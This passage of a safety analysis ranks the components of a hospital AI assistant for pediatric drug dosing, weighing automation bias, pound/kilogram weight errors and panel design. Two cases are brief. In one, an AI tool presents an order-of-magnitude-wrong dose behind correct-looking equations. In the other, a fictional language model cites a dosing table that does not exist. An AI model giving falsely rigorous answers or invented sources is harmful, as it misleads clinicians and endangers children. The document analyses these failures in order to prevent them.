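The calculator ranks low, even though it produces the number that reaches the child, because two other programs would have to miss an excessive dose before an arithmetic error could cause an overdose. Arithmetic is also the easiest part of the assistant to test. Even some language models can do it. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025), two models from 2024 got all nine of their dose calculations right, while 101 nurses averaged 93%. A third, smaller model got only about two thirds right, which is a good reason to use an ordinary calculator. The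 hospital should still test the calculator thoroughly, because its low rank means only that further redesign would achieve least there.

A wrong weight in the text entry box gets past the filter, the pharmacy's software and probably the pharmacist, even though the box looks harmless because it only holds a number. The box also bypasses the hospital record system's existing check of new weights against the child's age.

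The filter ranks high, even though its purpose is to prevent harm, because users may miss more errors when it fails than they would without it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients, each with one dangerous drug order on the list. Students missed 49.1% of these errors with no warning system and 8.3% with one that worked correctly. When the system failed to warn them, they missed 77.8%, even though the researchers had told them to check the drug reference themselves. The faulty system also gave a false warning about a safe drug each time, which may have distracted them, so the missing warning may not explain the whole increase.

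If those percentages held for any filter, a filter would reduce the number of missed errors only if it detected more than about 41% of all errors ((77.8 − 49.1) ÷ (77.8 − 8.3) ≈ 0.41). Most filters probably do. *Improving the Quality of Hospital Antibiotic Use* cites tests from 2008 to 2010 in which the average ordering system for children identified 62% of errors. At that rate, students would miss about 35% of errors overall, compared with 49.1%. But the assistant's filter detects none of the errors in which someone enters pounds as kilograms, so for those errors it may well do more harm than good.

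### Two versions of the answer panel

The hospital considers replacing its panel with one that shows where the dose came from:

| | Current panel | Proposed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 600 mg, in large bold type | 600 mg |
| Weight and unit | Not shown | 40 kg (88 lb), typed today |
| Formula | Not shown | 40 kg × 15 mg/kg = 600 mg |
| Source | Not shown | The drug reference's entry, with its edition date |
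| Tick | "Verified" | None |

The tick on the current panel means only that the filter found the dose within its limits. A busy doctor could easily think it means someone checked the dose for this child. Nothing on the screen looks wrong, because 600 mg is a normal dose for a 12-year-old. The panel is critical informational in the FAA's terms.

The proposed panel gives the doctor a reason to check "88 lb" against the small child on the bed, who is independent evidence of the weight. If doctors readily notice the mismatch, the panel becomes merely informational for this error. The pharmacist, who cannot see the child, might not benefit. Adding "age 5" next to the weight would help both.

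The formula could also backfire if a doctor checks that 40 × 15 is 600, feels reassured and looks no further. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely available AI tools on antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. For a two-year-old who weighed 10 kilograms, one answer used several correct equations but recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, less than half the dose in the literature. It also described this dose as 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour, about ten times the actual rate. The paper warns that such an appearance of rigour may be more dangerous than no answer.

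The source line needs similar care. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper on legal liability, describes a similar fictional case in which a hospital's language model gives an infant several times the right dose and cites a children's dosing table that does not exist. To prevent this, the panel should display the entry that retrieval found, not a reference written by the model.

To confirm the new rating, the hospital could randomly assign 30 emergency doctors to each of the two panels. The doctors would treat simulated patients of realistic size while nurses interrupted them. One case would contain a weight in pounds entered as kilograms. Only the first such error should count, because a doctor who has just caught a wrong weight will look for another. The test should also measure how many correct doses the doctors reject.

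Suppose 6 of 30 doctors catch the error with the current panel. If all 30 catch it with the proposed one, that is just enough to support a catch rate of 90% and the lower rating. If 21 catch it, the proposed panel is clearly better, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. In that case, the hospital should adopt the panel and leave it rated critical informational.

A study of pharmacists provides a partial model for this test. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, had 50 pharmacists judge whether pills matched a prescription, with help from an AI system that showed green ticks for matching features. The researchers selected images so that the AI was right 79% of the time instead of 98.5%, to get enough real AI errors to study. However, the AI approved a wrong pill in only 5 of every 100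 AI-assisted trials, and the published results are about trust. The hospital would need more trials in which the AI approves a wrong pill, and would have to count the errors that people caught.

### Fixing the box or the panel

The hospital can use the harm formula to decide which change to make first. Suppose the assistant suggests 20,000 doses a year and 40 of them use a weight in pounds. If doctors catch 20% of these errors with the current panel, 32 wrong doses get through. With the proposed panel and a catch rate of 70%, 12 get through. If the hospital keeps the current panel and adds an age check to the text entry box that stops 95% of the errors, 2 reach the panel and 1.6 get through.

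In Pennsylvania, 966 of the reported weight errors reached the patient, and 11 of those, about 1%, did harm. At that rate, the three designs would harm a child about once every three, seven and 55 years, respectively. These intervals are very rough, because hospitals do not report every error and the 1% comes from errors involving many drugs and mostly adult patients.

The 95% is invented, but a high figure is plausible. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) notes that only 2% of 17-month-old girls weigh more than 12.9 kilograms. If the box flagged any weight above that, it would miss a weight entered in pounds only if the girl weighed less than 5.9 kilograms (12.9 ÷ 2.2), which would be extraordinarily light at that age.

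However, the age check does not work when staff do not know the child's date of birth, as Stone (2026) points out in *Weighing All Patients in Kilograms*, a position statement for the Emergency Nurses Association. It can also raise false alarms. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's hospital where many patients had extremely low weights because of chronic illness and a growing number were obese. The designers of the order entry system had to write alerts that would remind doctors about the weight without wearing them out.

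Preventing the error at the scale is better still. Stone's statement recommends that hospitals disable weighing in pounds, and the FAA's guidance for launch companies lists "Shall use metric units" as a common safety requirement. Neither would stop a parent from giving a weight in pounds, so the hospital should use kilogram-only scales, add an age check to the box and adopt the new panel. The panel can reveal errors that the age check cannot, such as the use of an old edition of the drug reference.

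### How realistic the example is

The weight error is well documented. Bokser describes a 17-month-old girl whose weight was 25 pounds, which a triage nurse entered as 25 kilograms. The computer calculated 225 mg of an antibiotic instead of 113 mg, and she received four of the larger doses. Her only symptom was mild diarrhoea. No one in the emergency department noticed the error, but her mother, a medical student, caught it when she read the weight on the discharge papers. Although no AI was involved, the staff apparently trusted the computer's dose without looking at the weight used to calculate it.

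Confusion between pounds and kilograms accounted for 23.2% of the Pennsylvania reports. This is a share of reported weight errors, so it does not show how often doctors make the mistake. Only one of the 11 harmful events involved a child.

A doctor may well doubt that a five-year-old weighs 88 pounds, and another article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory says that clinicians often spot the error because the difference is so large. But a whole department missed a weight of 25 kilograms for a 17-month-old, which is just as absurd. The number has to be in front of someone who is thinking about the child's size, which is the main argument for the proposed panel.

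The evidence on pharmacists' checks is mixed. In one Pennsylvania case, a baby who weighed 5.6 kilograms was recorded as weighing 67. The pharmacy stopped an order for fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but only after the baby had received some during surgery. In another, a nurse mistakenly changed a premature baby's weight from 0.58 to 6 kilograms and corrected it within a minute, but the pharmacy had already used the wrong weight and sent about ten times the right amount of potassium. Staff double-checked the dose before giving it, then had to resuscitate the baby when its heart slowed. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) calls pharmacists' checks a critical but "heavily burdened" final safeguard. This supports giving their review no credit in the ranking.

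The language model is harder to judge in this example. In the study by Hambrick and colleagues, the tools' doses agreed with the literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% to 94%. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* found that four tools were 53.3% to 93.3% accurate at detecting errors in children's prescriptions. One of them, GPT-4o, scored 76.7% in English, although it made no mistakes in the nine calculations that Levin and colleagues set. Choosing the right dose is evidently harder than doing the multiplication, which supports ranking the model above the calculator. These were 2025 models or older, and several were free versions, so a hospital's assistant today would probably do better. A current model might even flag 40 kilograms as an unlikely weight for a five-year-old, but the hospital should not assume this without testing it.

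None of these studies measured how often doctors accept a wrong dose from a panel like the current one, so the 20% catch rate is a guess. There is better evidence that a good dosing tool can reduce errors. *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* reports a trial in which medical teams treated simulated children in cardiac arrest. With conventional methods, 36.2% of doses were wrong by more than 10%, compared with 15.5% when the teams used a dosing app. Withdrawing the assistant because its panel is dangerous could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented.

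### When to repeat the analysis

Each assumption in the ranking table can stop being true. The hospital should repeat at least part of the analysis when any of these things happens:

- The supplier updates the model. The new version may choose doses differently, so the hospital should repeat its tests with planted errors. It should ask each question several times, because Hambrick and colleagues found that the same tool often gave the same user different doses.
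- New people start using the assistant. Junior doctors may not know the usual doses, and in the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled. A doctor who prescribes by telephone cannot compare the weight with the child.
- The hospital introduces one-click ordering. If "add to order" places the order without a form to sign, the doctor loses the last chance to notice an extra zero, and the button moves from eighth place to near the top.
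- Pharmacists start using the assistant too. They would then see the same panel as the doctor, and their review would be less independent.
- Nurses start using the log to find out when a child last had a dose. A missing entry could then lead to a second dose, so the log would become safety-critical without any change to its code.

NASA's handbook says teams can reassess whether software is safety-critical as it develops or changes. A hospital that reassessed only when the version number changed would miss three of the five triggers on this list.

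It should also repeat the analysis when nothing obvious has changed. Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, examined prescribing at an Australian children's hospital after it introduced electronic ordering. They counted errors that the system helped cause and that could have done at least moderate harm. These fell from 1.49 per 100 orders at the start to 0.87 after a year, but after four years the rate was 1.11, not significantly different from the starting rate. The researchers suggest that the improvement may not have lasted because the hospital's managers could not easily identify these errors and new junior doctors arrived every year. When pharmacists re-entered the faulty orders five years after the system's introduction, its built-in guidance and alerts could have prevented only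 about a third of the errors.
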